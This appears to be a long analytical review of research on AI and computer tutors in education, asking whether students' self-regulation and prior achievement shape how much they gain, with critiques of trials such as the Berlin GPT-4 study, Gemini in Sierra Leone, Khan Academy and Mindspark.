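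Students who solved at least two problems a week with Goblins, an automated tutor, scored 0.11 SD higher on the year-end maths test than similar students who used it less or not at all. Half of the students used it that much, and they included English learners and students with disabilities, whom schools often find hard to engage. Liu thinks talking helped, because the tutor appeared as a cartoon of the student's own teacher and spoke Spanish and six other languages.

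The Goblins and Maryland studies differ in age group, subject, software and outcome, so comparing them can't show that Goblins worked because teachers stayed in charge, or that the Maryland tutor failed because students were left to decide. The Arizona study of Goblins was also not randomised, and students who did more problems may simply have been keener on maths. Two problems a week is a low threshold, and only 6% of students used Goblins for at least half an hour a week, much like the 5% who reach the recommended dose on other programs. The comparison does show that a tutor which depends on a teacher's assignments has little opportunity to displace them. Something similar holds for Khanmigo in Tennessee, which Oreopoulos and Low tested inside remedial sessions already on the timetable.

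Software can also provide the outside regulation that an automated tutor might displace. Georgia State University ran a randomised trial of a chatbot that texted students in an introductory government course two or three times a week. Campus Technology's *Virtual TA Boosts Student Success at Georgia State University* (2022) reports that the messages included deadline reminders, estimates of how long tasks would take, practice quizzes and feedback on progress. Students who received them were 16% more likely to earn at least a B. eCampus News' *Chatbot boosts student performance at Georgia State* (2022) reports that first-generation students who received them had final grades about 11 points higher than their peers.

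This is almost the opposite of the Maryland result. The Georgia State chatbot messaged students first, often directing them back to the coursework, while the Maryland tutor replied only when students asked questions. But the 11-point figure was an early result from one course. Later research on this kind of outreach found broadly similar effects across groups of students, so the evidence that reminders help is stronger than the evidence that they narrow gaps.

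In a smaller comparison that kept more of the teaching in place, a professor named Rojas at the University of Massachusetts banned AI in a morning class and allowed it, with guidance, in an afternoon class with the same lectures, slides, homework and exams. The Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Use of AI in the classroom doesn't lead to higher grades* (2025) reports no major differences in exam results or final grades. Rojas allowed AI in the afternoon class because afternoon students had usually done slightly worse, so the result could hide a small benefit.

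In the other comparison, *Verified, not generated* (2026), one half of a university course received AI-generated study materials that a named tutor had checked. Marks in that half held steady while marks in the other half fell. The share of marks below the boundary for an upper second, a good British degree classification, was 24.7 percentage points lower than the researchers would have expected without the materials, while the middle and top of the distribution didn't change. The researchers think the checking helped weaker students by sparing them from judging whether the material was right. If they are right, the benefit came from extra work by a teacher.

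### Online courses and what they replaced

Colleges and schools had already replaced face-to-face teaching on a larger scale by moving whole courses online. *Online Schooling*, by the economist Susan Dynarski in Education Next, reviewed the evidence several years before LLM tutors existed. Eric Bettinger and Susanna Loeb had compared online and face-to-face versions of the same courses at a large for-profit college. The online students earned lower grades, were less likely to succeed in later courses and more likely to drop out, and the least prepared students fared badly. Students who choose online courses are more often older, working full-time or raising children alone, so those who most need the flexibility may also have the least time to organise their own study.

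Dynarski also drew on a review by Maya Escueta and colleagues that included only studies with strong evidence of cause and effect. Students generally learned less when they had no face-to-face teaching. But in blended courses, which combine online material with classroom time, they did about as well as in traditional ones. This suggests some time with a teacher may be enough to prevent most of the loss.

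Two randomised trials of online algebra in schools reached opposite results:

| | Chicago | Maine and Vermont |
|---|---|---|
| Students | High school students who had failed algebra | Eighth graders ready for algebra early |
| What the online course replaced | A face-to-face algebra course | A face-to-face general maths course |
| Effect on algebra scores (SD) | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| Later outcome, online students | 66% passed the course | 51% completed advanced maths courses |
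| Later outcome, other students | 78% passed the course | 26% completed advanced maths courses |

In Chicago, 17 high schools ran summer courses for students who needed to make up a credit. Researchers assigned students to an online or face-to-face version only after they had attended a few classes, so no-shows don't explain why the online students did worse. In Maine and Vermont, some small schools didn't offer algebra in eighth grade. Students at these schools who took it online unsurprisingly learned much more algebra than classmates in general maths, and they were about twice as likely to complete at least Algebra II by tenth grade.

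Dynarski concludes that online courses suit well-prepared students and that struggling students do better face to face. That is sensible, but the two trials differed in both who took the online course and what it replaced. In Chicago it replaced a teacher teaching the same algebra, while in Maine and Vermont no such teacher was available. Strong students might also have lost 0.2 SD by giving up a good algebra teacher, and Dynarski notes that the eighth graders may have learned even more from a face-to-face algebra class, but neither trial tested this.

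## Trials that measured self-regulation directly

Like most research on automated tutors, the two algebra trials recorded what students already knew but not how they managed their studying. To find out whether self-regulation changes what students gain from a tutor, researchers have to measure it beforehand, give the tutor to a random half of the students, and compare its effect on strong and weak self-regulators. If the tutor adds more to the scores of strong self-regulators, self-regulation is a moderator of the tutor's effect. Higher scores among strong self-regulators with a tutor don't show this on their own, because these students usually score higher without one too.

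### Who should control the lesson?

In 1957 the psychologist Lee Cronbach argued that researchers should ask which teaching method suits which learner, not only which method works best on average. In *Aptitudes and Instructional Methods* (1977), Cronbach and Richard Snow reviewed two decades of attempts to find such matches, which they called aptitude-treatment interactions. An "aptitude" here is any characteristic that affects how someone responds to teaching. Few of the interactions appeared consistently across studies. In one of the more consistent ones, able students did relatively well when the teaching left a lot to them, while weaker students needed more structure.

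Computers made this easy to study, because a program can let the student choose what to look at next (learner control) or show everyone the same screens in the same order (program control). Young (1996), in *The Effect of Self-Regulated Learning Strategies on Performance*, compared the two with 26 seventh-graders in Florida. They filled in a questionnaire about their study habits, with statements such as "I keep working until I finish", and a day later took a computer lesson on advertising tricks. Young split them into strong and weak self-regulators and randomly assigned half of each group to each version of the lesson. Their average scores on the test afterwards were:

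| | Student chose the screens | Program chose the screens |
|---|---|---|
| Strong self-regulators | 73% | 65% |
| Weak self-regulators | 37% | 68% |
| Gap (points) | 36 | −3 |

This result fits a theory of self-regulation almost too neatly. The weak self-regulators who had control opened about ten of the 24 screens and spent about 12 minutes on the lesson, the same as the strong ones, so they didn't give up early. They may have thought less about what they read, or they may have been weaker students in general, which Young couldn't rule out without a measure of ability. Each of the four groups had only six or seven children. The gap was 39 points larger under learner control, but by Young's figures the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from almost zero to about 78. Young doubted that the result would replicate.

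Larger studies had less clear results. McManus (1998), in *Self-Regulated Learning And Web-Based Hypermedia Learning Environments*, gave 119 undergraduates one of six versions of a lesson, which varied in how open they left the order of the material. The interaction between self-regulation and openness just missed statistical significance (p = 0.054). Klein and Keller (1990) found that ability and students' belief that results depended on their own actions both predicted scores, but who controlled the lesson made no difference.

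The result that fits the theory least well comes from *Learner Control, Expertise, and Self-Regulation* (Saw, 2011), a study of about 200 students using an online statistics tutorial. Saw predicted that program control would help weak self-regulators most, but it helped novices instead. They learned less and felt more frustrated when they had to make the choices themselves, while students who had already taken a statistics course learned equally well either way. Students who reported better self-regulation did learn more, but the link was no longer significant once Saw accounted for whether they had taken a statistics course, so prior knowledge may sometimes explain apparent effects of study habits.

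### An economics test in Berlin

The experiment by Fischer and colleagues asked a similar question about an LLM tutor. In February 2025, 336 students came to a laboratory at the Technical University of Berlin and sat in separate cubicles. They first read five pages of an economics textbook for 15 minutes and took a 25-question multiple-choice test, which gave the researchers a baseline. Then they had 25 minutes to study seven more pages for a second test of the same length. Each correct answer earned €0.25, and nobody had the textbook or the tutor during the tests. (The researchers excluded two students whom they caught cheating, which left 334.)

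Students were randomly assigned to one of three ways of studying for the second test. One group of 112 had only the textbook. Another 102 had the textbook on one half of the screen and a chatbot based on GPT-4 on the other for the full 25 minutes. The remaining 120 read for ten minutes before the same chatbot appeared. The chatbot could look up relevant passages in the course material before replying.

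Fischer and colleagues expected students to do best if they had to wait before using the chatbot. They reasoned that students need to understand some of a text before they can ask good questions about it, and that having the chatbot from the start would tempt them to skip the reading.

The experiment doesn't support that idea. Across both kinds of access, students scored an average of 0.23 SD higher than students with the textbook alone. The gain was 0.34 SD with free access and 0.13 SD with delayed access, though the latter was not significantly different from zero. The difference between the two kinds of access was borderline (p = 0.066), so the experiment doesn't establish that delaying access does harm.

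The chat records suggest why waiting didn't help. Students with free access still read for nearly six minutes on average before their first question, then asked more as they went along. Those who had to wait ten minutes sent a burst of questions as soon as the chatbot appeared, then fewer and fewer. The researchers think confusion built up during the wait and would have been better cleared up at once. The second group also had the tutor for 15 minutes instead of 25, which may explain the result too.

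Students were poor judges of both when to use the tutor and how much they had improved. The textbook group thought students should read for about 17 minutes before turning to an AI tutor, three times as long as the most successful group read. After the test, both tutor groups were about 0.2 SD more confident than the textbook group, although the students who had to wait had hardly improved.

### Did better self-regulators gain more?

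Fischer and colleagues reported that the tutor helped students with stronger self-regulation the most. They based this on two questions, one about how much students put off important learning tasks and the other about how important it was to them not to get bored during the experiment. They also split the students by first-test score, how often they read books for pleasure, and experience with AI. The table gives the tutor's estimated effect in each half of the sample, with the two tutor groups combined.

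| Students compared | Effect on the first group (SD) | Effect on the second group (SD) | Difference (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procrastinate less / more | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.22 (0.20) |
| Care less / more about avoiding boredom | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.48 (0.20) |
| Lower / higher score on first test | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.18 (0.21) |
| Read books more / less often | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.22 (0.20) |
| Less / more experience with AI | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.04 (0.21) |

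The standard error shows how much an estimate would typically vary by chance, and a difference usually has to be about twice its standard error before researchers call it significant. The difference for procrastination falls well short of that. Because both estimates in the first row are uncertain, the data are compatible with procrastinators gaining anywhere from 0.6 SD less than the others to nearly 0.2 SD more. The row therefore doesn't show that the tutor works for people who don't procrastinate and fails for people who do, even though the 0.35 is significant and the 0.13 isn't.

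Of the five differences, only the one for boredom is significant, at about p = 0.016. If none of these characteristics mattered, five tests would still produce at least one "significant" difference about 23% of the time. The simplest correction for running five tests requires p to be below 0.01, which the boredom result does not meet. Fischer and colleagues made no such correction, and they describe these comparisons as "merely suggestive", partly because an experiment large enough to detect an average effect is usually too small to compare effects between groups.

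The boredom result is also odd. Among students with the same first-test score, those who cared about avoiding boredom did about 0.32 SD better than the others with the textbook alone, but about 0.16 SD worse with a tutor. If caring about boredom were a sign of weak self-regulation, these students should have struggled most when they had only a textbook for 25 minutes. Either the question measures something else, or the textbook group happened to include some unusually good students who dislike being bored. Wanting to avoid boredom isn't obviously a failing, and students who know they get bored may have learned to manage it.

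Both measures are self-reports, and Fischer and colleagues don't report when they asked the questions. If they asked at the end, the answers could partly reflect the experiment. For example, students who had just spent 25 minutes alone with a microeconomics textbook might answer questions about boredom differently than they would have beforehand.

The analysis also leaves out a comparison that Young's study suggests. A compulsory ten minutes of reading is a form of program control, so it might have helped procrastinators even if it did nothing for students in general. Fischer and colleagues combined the two tutor groups, so their results can't show whether it did. Separating the groups would have left only about 50 or 60 students in each cell.

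### Less knowledge and better habits

Fischer and colleagues report that the students who gained most were those who knew less to begin with and those who regulated their study better. Both can be true, even though good self-regulators tend to know more, because students with less prior knowledge have more left to learn and self-regulation helps students learn more of what they don't yet know.

Suppose that with the textbook alone, students with a weak background would get 12 questions wrong and those with a strong background would get 6 wrong. Suppose also that good self-regulators use the tutor well enough to fix a third of their mistakes, and poor self-regulators fix a sixth. A good self-regulator with a weak background then gets four more questions right, a poor self-regulator with a strong background gets one more, and the other two types get two more each. If all four types are equally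 common, students with weak backgrounds gain twice as much on average as those with strong ones, and good self-regulators gain twice as much as poor ones.

If every student with a strong background also regulated well, and every student with a weak background regulated badly, both groups would gain two questions. A trial that recorded only prior knowledge would show that the tutor helped everyone equally, even though better self-regulation would have doubled the weaker students' gain. This is one reason a result about high and low scorers, such as the one from Yi and colleagues, can't stand in for a result about self-regulation.

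The evidence from Berlin is weak for both halves of the explanation. The difference by first-test score was 0.18 SD with a standard error of 0.21, so the evidence for it is no stronger than the evidence on procrastination.

Fischer and colleagues conclude that AI "cannot compensate for weak self-regulation", but that it didn't make it worse in their setting. They seem to mean that distractible students and procrastinators were no worse off with the tutor than without it. But on the estimates for procrastination, the gap would still widen by 0.22 SD, even with no one doing worse. The researchers recognise that gaps could grow, and warn that schools could widen them by using AI to save money on teachers. The claim that no one did worse is also a little too confident, because for students who cared about boredom the margin of error includes a loss of about a quarter of an SD. The experiment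 didn't test whether using a tutor changes students' self-regulation.

As in *StudentBench*, all students had the same study time and had already shown up, which may be the hardest part for procrastinators. They also couldn't finish early or open another website, so the experiment doesn't show who would have used the tutor at home.

It also does not show how long the gains last, because the test came straight after studying. In the essay-writing experiment, students kept their gains for a week. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, report that the advantage from AI among its 211 undergraduates was 0.28 SD on the first test and 0.21 SD on the second. Whether such gains last equally well for procrastinators is unknown.

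### A button that reveals the answer

A longer experiment found almost the reverse of the Berlin result on free access. Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani built a chess-training app and gave it to members of chess clubs for 12 weeks. There were 216 participants, about half of them 18 or younger, according to Glessmer (2026) in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*. Poulidis explains in *AI-Enabled Chess Training* that the app automatically alerted everyone when a position contained an important opportunity, then gave feedback on their move. A randomly chosen group could also press a button to see the best move at any time.

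The players without the button improved by 64% and those with it by 30%. The difference remained when the researchers retested the players some weeks after training. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* reports that players used the button sparingly at first but by the end were asking for the answer every three or four moves. They knew this was bad for them, and one said that it "won't win me games against humans later on".

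The researchers call the group with the button "self-regulated", but this describes the app rather than the players. Even strong players overused the button, while those who played because they enjoyed chess held back somewhat more. Neither skill nor enjoyment is the same as self-regulation, though. Players with the button also completed fewer training games, so part of their disadvantage may come from less practice. Since both groups had AI tips, the experiment can't show how either would have compared with ordinary training.

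The results most likely differ because the chess button gave players the solution to the exact problem in front of them. The Berlin chatbot could explain the textbook, but students hadn't seen the test questions, so they couldn't ask it for the answers. Time also matters, because 25 minutes is too short for a bad habit to form. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of the research, similarly concludes that gains depend on how a tutor structures its help, how students engage with it, what researchers compare it with and when they test.

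A trial of an LLM tutor for mathematical proofs suggests that less confident students may do better or worse with AI depending on the tool. In *Generative AI alone may not be enough*, Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2025) studied 148 students and measured their self-efficacy, or belief that they could succeed, which is one part of self-regulation. Less confident students used a general maths chatbot more, which partly accounted for their lower midterm scores. They also made more use of a tool that reviewed their own attempts at proofs, and use of this tool was associated with higher final exam scores. Students chose how much to use each tool, so these links may not be causal.

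### When self-regulation is the outcome

Much of the research with "AI" and "self-regulated learning" in the title is about whether using AI improves students' self-regulation. The Berlin question was whether students who already regulate their study well learn more from AI. Answering one doesn't answer the other. A tutor might make every student better at planning and still teach the most maths to those who planned well at the start. It might also leave everyone's habits unchanged and help the worst planners most, by planning for them.

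*Artificial intelligence and learner autonomy* (Achuthan, 2025), a meta-analysis of 32 studies with 3,029 participants, found that AI improved self-regulated learning by 1.6 standard deviations (SD). An effect that large would take a student from the middle of a class to about the 95th percentile, which is hard to believe. The p-value of 0.032 implies a margin of error of roughly 1.5 SD either way. Gains on separate parts of self-regulation were much smaller, at 0.38 SD for planning, monitoring and other thinking skills and 0.51 SD for motivation. Results for behaviour, such as managing time, were inconsistent.

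Another meta-analysis, *Phase-Specific Effects of AI in Self-Regulated Learning*, found an overall gain of 0.51 SD across 35 studies. Achuthan found the largest effects in forethought, before the work begins, but *AI support in self-regulated learning* (2026), which appears to be the published version of *Phase-Specific Effects*, found a smaller effect in forethought (0.40 SD) than in the performance phase (0.57 SD).

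A more basic problem is that many of the studies rely on questionnaires. A student whose tutor sets the goals and draws up a timetable may truthfully report that her studying has become better planned, even if she couldn't plan it alone. *Phase-Specific Effects* itself concludes that AI supports the task at hand but that its ability to build skills students can use elsewhere "remains unproven".

Individual trials have had mixed results. In *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, disadvantaged students who received online mentoring with AI support rated their own self-regulation higher than a control group did, and the difference remained at follow-up. But the programme also taught planning and reflection directly, so the AI support may not have caused the difference. *Explanations from ChatGPT* (2026) found no significant effect on how 50 language learners rated their own metacognition.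 In one of two school physics trials in *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (2025), self-regulated learning fell by 0.48 SD among high achievers who had to use an AI feedback system, and their physics scores did not improve significantly. Perhaps these students already had good routines and had to give them up to follow the system's.

Researchers can also build self-regulation into the tutor. In *When More Engagement Doesn't Mean More Learning*, Barth, Thorgeirsson and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary LLM tutor with two guided ones among 1,059 students in an introductory programming course. One of the guided tutors was instructed to lead students through Zimmerman's cycle of planning, monitoring and reflection. Over six weeks, students with the guided tutors spent longer on their tasks and wrote longer messages, but the researchers found no significant differences on the four outcomes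 they had specified in advance. The trial shows that a tutor can get students to carry out the steps of self-regulation without a detectable benefit, but it did not test whether weak self-regulators needed the guidance more.

Meta-analyses could answer the Berlin question if enough trials reported the tutor's effect separately for students who started with strong and weak self-regulation. Most look instead for differences between studies. *A Meta-Analysis of LLM Effects on Students across Qualification, Socialisation, and Subjectification* (2025), for example, found larger gains in knowledge and skills when the LLM acted as a tutor and when students used it for at least eight weeks. Both are features of the programmes, so they don't show which students in each programme gained.

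## Trials that compared stronger and weaker students

Researchers studying who benefits from an automated tutor usually compare students by earlier achievement, because schools already have their test scores. Earlier achievement is only a rough measure of self-regulation, since a low score may reflect poor planning or a missed year of fractions.

Study habits can also change quickly. *Counting days is a spacing incentive* compared students who had an incentive to practise on many different days with students who had an incentive to answer many questions. The first group practised on 38.5 days on average and the second on 17.3, although they answered similar numbers of questions (415 and 393). The first group averaged 85.3% on the final exam and the second 81.7%, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The researchers credit the incentive with helping students with low grades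 reach their potential, which suggests that poorly timed practice was partly what had held some of them back.

A trial that records only students' earlier scores can miss an effect of self-regulation. Suppose a tutor adds 0.20 SD more for each standard deviation of self-regulation, and earlier scores have no separate effect on the gain. If the correlation between earlier scores and self-regulation is 0.3, students one standard deviation above average in scores are, on average, only 0.3 standard deviations above average in self-regulation. They would gain an extra 0.06 SD, which most trials are too small to detect. Family background, which Liu and colleagues used when they compared first-generation students in Maryland with others, is probably an even weaker proxy for self-regulation.

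### Half the maths lessons in Sierra Leone

The clearest recent case of a tutor helping stronger students more is a randomised trial in Port Loko District, Sierra Leone. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), written with the education organisation Fab AI, reports the trial, which covered 1,763 students aged 13 or older in 48 classrooms at 12 junior secondary schools. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose half of the maths classrooms to use Guided Learning, a setting in Google's Gemini chatbot that leads students through a problem with questions. The other classrooms kept their usual lessons.

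Teachers led the lessons throughout and were to use Gemini in two of their four weekly maths lessons for eight weeks in late 2025, or 12 hours in total. The teacher introduced the topic and gave students a prompt to type in. Students then worked in pairs on one device, one typing while the other took notes and helped with the thinking, before a class discussion. They swapped roles each lesson. Teachers in both groups had the same one-day training, so the training doesn't explain the results. An outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which students had used Gemini.

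Students in the Gemini classrooms scored 0.258 SD higher at the end, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49. That would move a student in the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. But the benefit depended heavily on where students started. For each standard deviation of maths skill at the outset, the effect rose by 0.195 SD (confidence interval 0.07 to 0.32). If the relationship is a straight line, the estimates are:

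**effect = 0.250 + 0.195 × starting score in SD**

A student one standard deviation (SD) below average would gain about 0.06 SD, and a student one SD above average would gain about 0.45 SD. The margin of error around the lower figure must be wide, so the weaker student may gain nothing.

In the same model, students from the same school and grade who started one standard deviation apart finished, on average, 0.19 standard deviations apart in the ordinary classrooms and 0.38 apart in the Gemini classrooms. Both figures are well below one, probably because the first test was noisy, and students who had an unusually good day on it tend to score closer to the average later. This noise also hides some of the real difference between strong and weak students, so the tutor's advantage for strong students may be larger than estimated.

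### Why the stronger students gained more

Unequal use is unlikely to explain the stronger student's larger gain. Of the 871 students in the Gemini classrooms, 69% reached the requested 12 hours, and classrooms averaged about 15 hours. Google estimates that each hour added 0.016 SD. At that rate, the strong student in the example would have needed about 24 more hours than the weak one to gain an extra 0.39 SD, which is more time than most classrooms offered any student.

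Copying doesn't explain much either. One of Google's models classified the messages and found that only 5% belonged to conversations in which students mainly wanted answers, and that 2% of Gemini's messages gave a direct solution. But students may not have been thinking for all the time they attended. Nine teachers described pairing a strong student with a weak one, which may have let the stronger partner do most of the reasoning. Because students shared devices, the researchers couldn't link conversations to individual scores, so they can't tell how often this happened.

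The researchers suspect that motivation, digital literacy and reading skill matter. In focus groups, 11 teachers brought up students' trouble with reading and writing. One described children calling for help "from all angles" because they couldn't follow the text. Yet students who did better on the trial's reading test did not detectably gain more. The effect of Gemini was 0.03 SD smaller for each additional standard deviation of reading skill, with a standard error of 0.06. Perhaps partners and teachers read aloud for those who struggled. The benefit also did not differ clearly between girls and boys, or between students who were old for their grade and those who weren't.

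The estimated effect did differ greatly by grade, at about 0.35 SD in grade 8 and −0.08 in grade 7. Only 16 of the 48 classrooms were in grade 7, so a few unusual classes could have strongly affected that estimate. Still, the difference complicates the main result. If eighth-graders started with higher scores, as one would expect, some of the 0.195 could come from whole classes benefiting more, not from strong students pulling away from their classmates. A school would need to respond quite differently to those two problems.

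The Sierra Leone trial did not measure self-regulation. For self-regulation alone to explain the result, its influence would have to be very large. Assuming a correlation of 0.3 between self-regulation and maths scores, the tutor's effect would have to rise by 0.65 SD for every standard deviation of self-regulation. Gaps in knowledge seem a more likely part of the explanation. One teacher said that some of the children didn't know their times tables, which would make a lesson on ratios hard to follow however well they planned. Ghahramani writes in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (2026) that Google plans to look more closely at metacognition in later trials.

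### Three years of Khan Academy

Stronger students also benefited more than weaker ones in a study of ordinary American classrooms that used software without an LLM. In *Computer-assisted learning in the real world*, Eames, Brunskill and colleagues (2026) followed students in districts that had licensed Khan Academy's MAP Accelerator. The data included 490,000 observations of 214,000 students, with 11,000 teachers in 1,000 schools, according to On EdTech's *Interesting reads this week* (2026).

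Nobody assigned these students to practise, and keen students practise more, so the researchers replaced each student's own minutes with the average for the rest of the class. Yamkovenko, one of the Khan Academy employees on the team, gives the example of a class of 30, where they would use the average for the other 29. The researchers then compared each teacher's years of heavier use with the same teacher's years of lighter use, so a gifted teacher who always uses a lot of Khan Academy can't create a false effect. They also allowed for lasting differences between students.

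Something else a teacher changed in the same year could still explain the result. The researchers found no link between increases in maths practice and reading scores, which would have suggested better teaching in general. Use also tended to rise and fall together across a school, as it would if school policy drove the changes. These checks are reassuring, but both patterns would also appear if a school adopted a new maths plan with more software and better maths lessons.

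A class that practised for 6.6 hours over the year, about 11 minutes a week, gained 0.031 SD compared with no practice, or a little under 0.005 SD an hour. Gains rose roughly linearly with practice time, to a projected 0.085 SD at the recommended 30 minutes a week.

Higher achievers gained most, partly because they spent longer on the program and partly because they got through more skills. At ordinary levels of use, the gap between the stronger and weaker halves of a class would grow by only about 0.06 SD in a year, even if the weaker half gained nothing from its 6.6 hours and the stronger half gained double the average. The gap could grow faster in schools that used the program much more.

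Stanford's *Even small amounts of online math practice can improve skills* reports that stronger and weaker students benefited more equally when researchers measured use by skills mastered instead of time spent. Emma Brunskill, a Stanford computer scientist who co-authored the study and sits on Khan Academy's research advisory board, therefore advises teachers to track progress rather than time. In *Multiple Studies Show Khan Academy Drives Learning Gains*, Grimaldi puts the benefit of 30 more minutes a week, or 60 more skills a year, at 0.09 to 0.18 SD.

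The advice is sensible, but a more equal benefit per skill doesn't give students an equal chance to benefit, because some master skills faster than others. In the earlier Khan Academy data, students in districts with few English learners got through about two-thirds more skills an hour than those in districts with many, so they would gain more from each hour even if each skill helped every student equally.

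### Do weaker students learn more slowly?

Kenneth Koedinger and colleagues found in 2023 that students who practise improve at similar rates from one problem to the next, even though they differ a great deal in what they know at the start. This seems to contradict the findings above.

Students with weak maths tend to do badly in introductory chemistry. They may know less chemistry at the start, or they may learn it more slowly. Tests before and after a course can't easily separate these explanations, but records of every practice problem can. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* draws on more than 612,000 interactions with an online general chemistry course at two-year colleges. Students' knowledge at the start varied strongly, but their rate of learning barely depended on their maths preparation, even on topics with a lot of maths.

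Students who learn at the same rate can remain far apart. Suppose each practice problem multiplies a student's odds of getting the next one right by 1.15 (odds of 4 to 1 mean an 80% chance). One student starts with a 70% chance of a right answer and another with a 50% chance.

| Problems completed | Stronger student | Weaker student |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 50% |
| 4 | 80% | 64% |
| 10 | 90% | 80% |

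Both students learn at the same rate, but the weaker one needs ten problems to reach the level the stronger one reaches in four. If each skill takes them this long and the program moves students on at 80%, after 40 problems the stronger student has mastered ten skills and the weaker one four.

This removes much of the conflict with Eames and colleagues. Koedinger measured learning per problem, while they measured it per hour of class practice. Students who learn equally from each problem can still master very different numbers of skills in an hour, especially if the stronger students also work faster. The finding that benefits are more equal per skill is also consistent with this explanation.

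The evidence that students learn at similar rates has limits. Learning rates are estimated only from the practice students did, so a student who gives up after two problems hardly affects them. The estimates also use answers given inside the software, where students may have hints, while Eames and colleagues used an outside test. And when each student answers only a few problems on each skill, a statistical model can easily make students look more alike than they are. But if students do learn at similar rates, that casts doubt on the simulation by Doroudi and Brunskill, in which fast learners were six times as likely as slow ones to pick up a skill from each problem.

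The results from Sierra Leone are harder to explain. Students there had roughly equal time with the tutor, so if they had learned equally from each problem, their gains should have been fairly equal, but they were far from equal. The weaker students may have worked through fewer problems themselves, or the problems may have required too much prior knowledge for practice to help. Either explanation would be compatible with Koedinger's result, from which we can conclude little about students who can't yet do the practice.

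### Mindspark: equal gains from unequal starts

Mindspark, a maths and Hindi program from India, uses a diagnostic test to set each student's starting level. In a 2019 paper, Karthik Muralidharan, Abhijeet Singh and Alejandro Ganimian reported a trial of it in after-school centres. Students gained 0.37 SD in maths and 0.23 SD in Hindi in four and a half months. But only 314 students received the program, their families had volunteered, and the sessions were in addition to regular school.

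Muralidharan and Singh (2025), in *Adapting for scale*, tested a version of Mindspark that ordinary schools could run. They randomly assigned 40 public schools in Rajasthan, with about 6,500 students, to use the program and 40 others to continue as usual. Students used it in a computer lab for between a quarter and half of their maths and Hindi lesson time. Their regular teacher went with them, and a locally hired assistant kept the machines running.

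After 18 months, the Mindspark schools were 0.22 SD ahead in maths and 0.20 SD ahead in Hindi. The researchers found no difference in benefit by starting score, gender or family circumstances. Weaker students improved more on easy questions and stronger students on difficult ones, as expected if each was working at a suitable level.

Muralidharan and Singh add that weaker students gained more in relative terms, because their counterparts in ordinary schools were learning so little. This larger relative gain did not narrow the gap between weaker and stronger students. The control group as a whole gained about 0.44 SD in maths. Suppose, for illustration, that its weaker half gained 0.22 SD and its stronger half 0.66 SD. Adding 0.22 SD to each doubles what the weaker students learn and increases what the stronger ones learn by only a third. The gap between the halves still grows by 0.44 SD,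 exactly as it would have without the program.

Doubling what a struggling student learns is still a large benefit. It happened because the average eighth-grader in these schools was working at a fourth-grade level, and some were at a second-grade level. Such students learn very little from a lesson in the eighth-grade textbook, so they lose little when a tutor replaces it. A tutor that displaces teaching may do the least harm to students who were already too far behind to learn much from that teaching.

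However, the gains did not show up in school exams. Muralidharan and Singh think this is because the exams cover grade-level work, while many students were practising material from years earlier. A student who moves from third-grade to fifth-grade maths may still fail the eighth-grade exam just as badly as before. Students who make the same gains on a broad test can therefore see quite different changes in their exam marks.

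A further trial, which again used Mindspark (de Barros and Ganimian, 2023), isolated the effect of matching work to each student. In *Which Students Benefit from Personalized Learning*, de Barros and Ganimian (2021) found that personalised instruction raised maths scores by only 0.05 SD on average, which could have been chance, but by 0.22 SD among students in the lowest quarter of their grade. If both estimates are right, the other three-quarters gained almost nothing on average. This is the best evidence here of an automated tutor narrowing a gap, though it comes from one subgroup.

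### Supervised practice, with and without a human teacher

When supervisors ran regular Khan Academy sessions in Indian boarding schools, students at every level gained a lot. Oreopoulos and colleagues estimate gains of 0.52 standard deviations for the top third by starting score, 0.41 for the middle third and 0.38 for the bottom third. The top third's estimated gain was about 1.4 times the bottom third's, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. In Sierra Leone, students one standard deviation above average gained about eight times as much as students one standard deviation below.

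Both groups of schools had Khan Academy, so this comparison is mainly about supervision. Between 55% and 60% of students on the schools' estimated rolls are missing from the analysis, which needed scores from both the first and last tests. Oreopoulos and colleagues found no significant difference in missing students between the two groups of schools, but if the weakest students were the most likely to leave or miss a test, the figure for the bottom third describes only those who stayed and took both tests.

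The evidence from remedial classes in Tennessee is similar but less precise, since Oreopoulos and Low found no clear difference in benefit by starting score. In *Mobile education builds resilience during shocks in five countries*, human instructors taught children by phone at each child's level, and children with strong and weak starting skills benefited about equally. *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles* (Gurung, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites preliminary evidence that lower-performing students benefit more than others when human tutors work alongside the software.

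Results from voluntary practice in medical school look more like the American Khan Academy data. *Real-World Impact and Educational Effectiveness of an AI-Powered Medical History-Taking System* compared heavy and light users among 157 medical students. Near the top of the group, heavy users scored 2.9 points higher on the final exam than light users. Near the bottom, the difference was only 0.4 points and could have been chance. These students chose how much to practise, so the software may not have caused either difference.

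### What separates the trials

Four of the studies of maths software differ in two features that might explain their results.

| Study | Time on the software | Level of the work | Who gained more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, Sierra Leone | Timetabled | One topic for the whole class | Stronger students |
| Khan Academy, United States | Varied widely | Students moved at their own pace | Stronger students |
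| Khan Academy, India | Timetabled and supervised | Recent class units, then catch-up courses | No clear difference |
| Mindspark, Rajasthan | Timetabled and supervised | Matched to each student | No difference |

A tutor may be least likely to widen a gap when the school sets aside time for it and the work suits each student's level. In the American classrooms, students could work at their own pace, but the stronger ones practised more. In Sierra Leone, nearly everyone had the time, but students who lacked the basics faced the same topic as everyone else. Narrowing the gap may require more than these two conditions, because Mindspark met both in Rajasthan and the gap still grew about as much as it would have without the program.

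None of the four studies behind this pattern was designed to test it, and other explanations fit nearly as well. Only the Sierra Leone trial used an LLM tutor, and weak students may find it harder to type a useful reply than to choose an answer. That trial was also by far the shortest of the four. The Indian Khan Academy schools began with work tied to recent lessons, much as in Sierra Leone, but showed no clear difference between strong and weak students.

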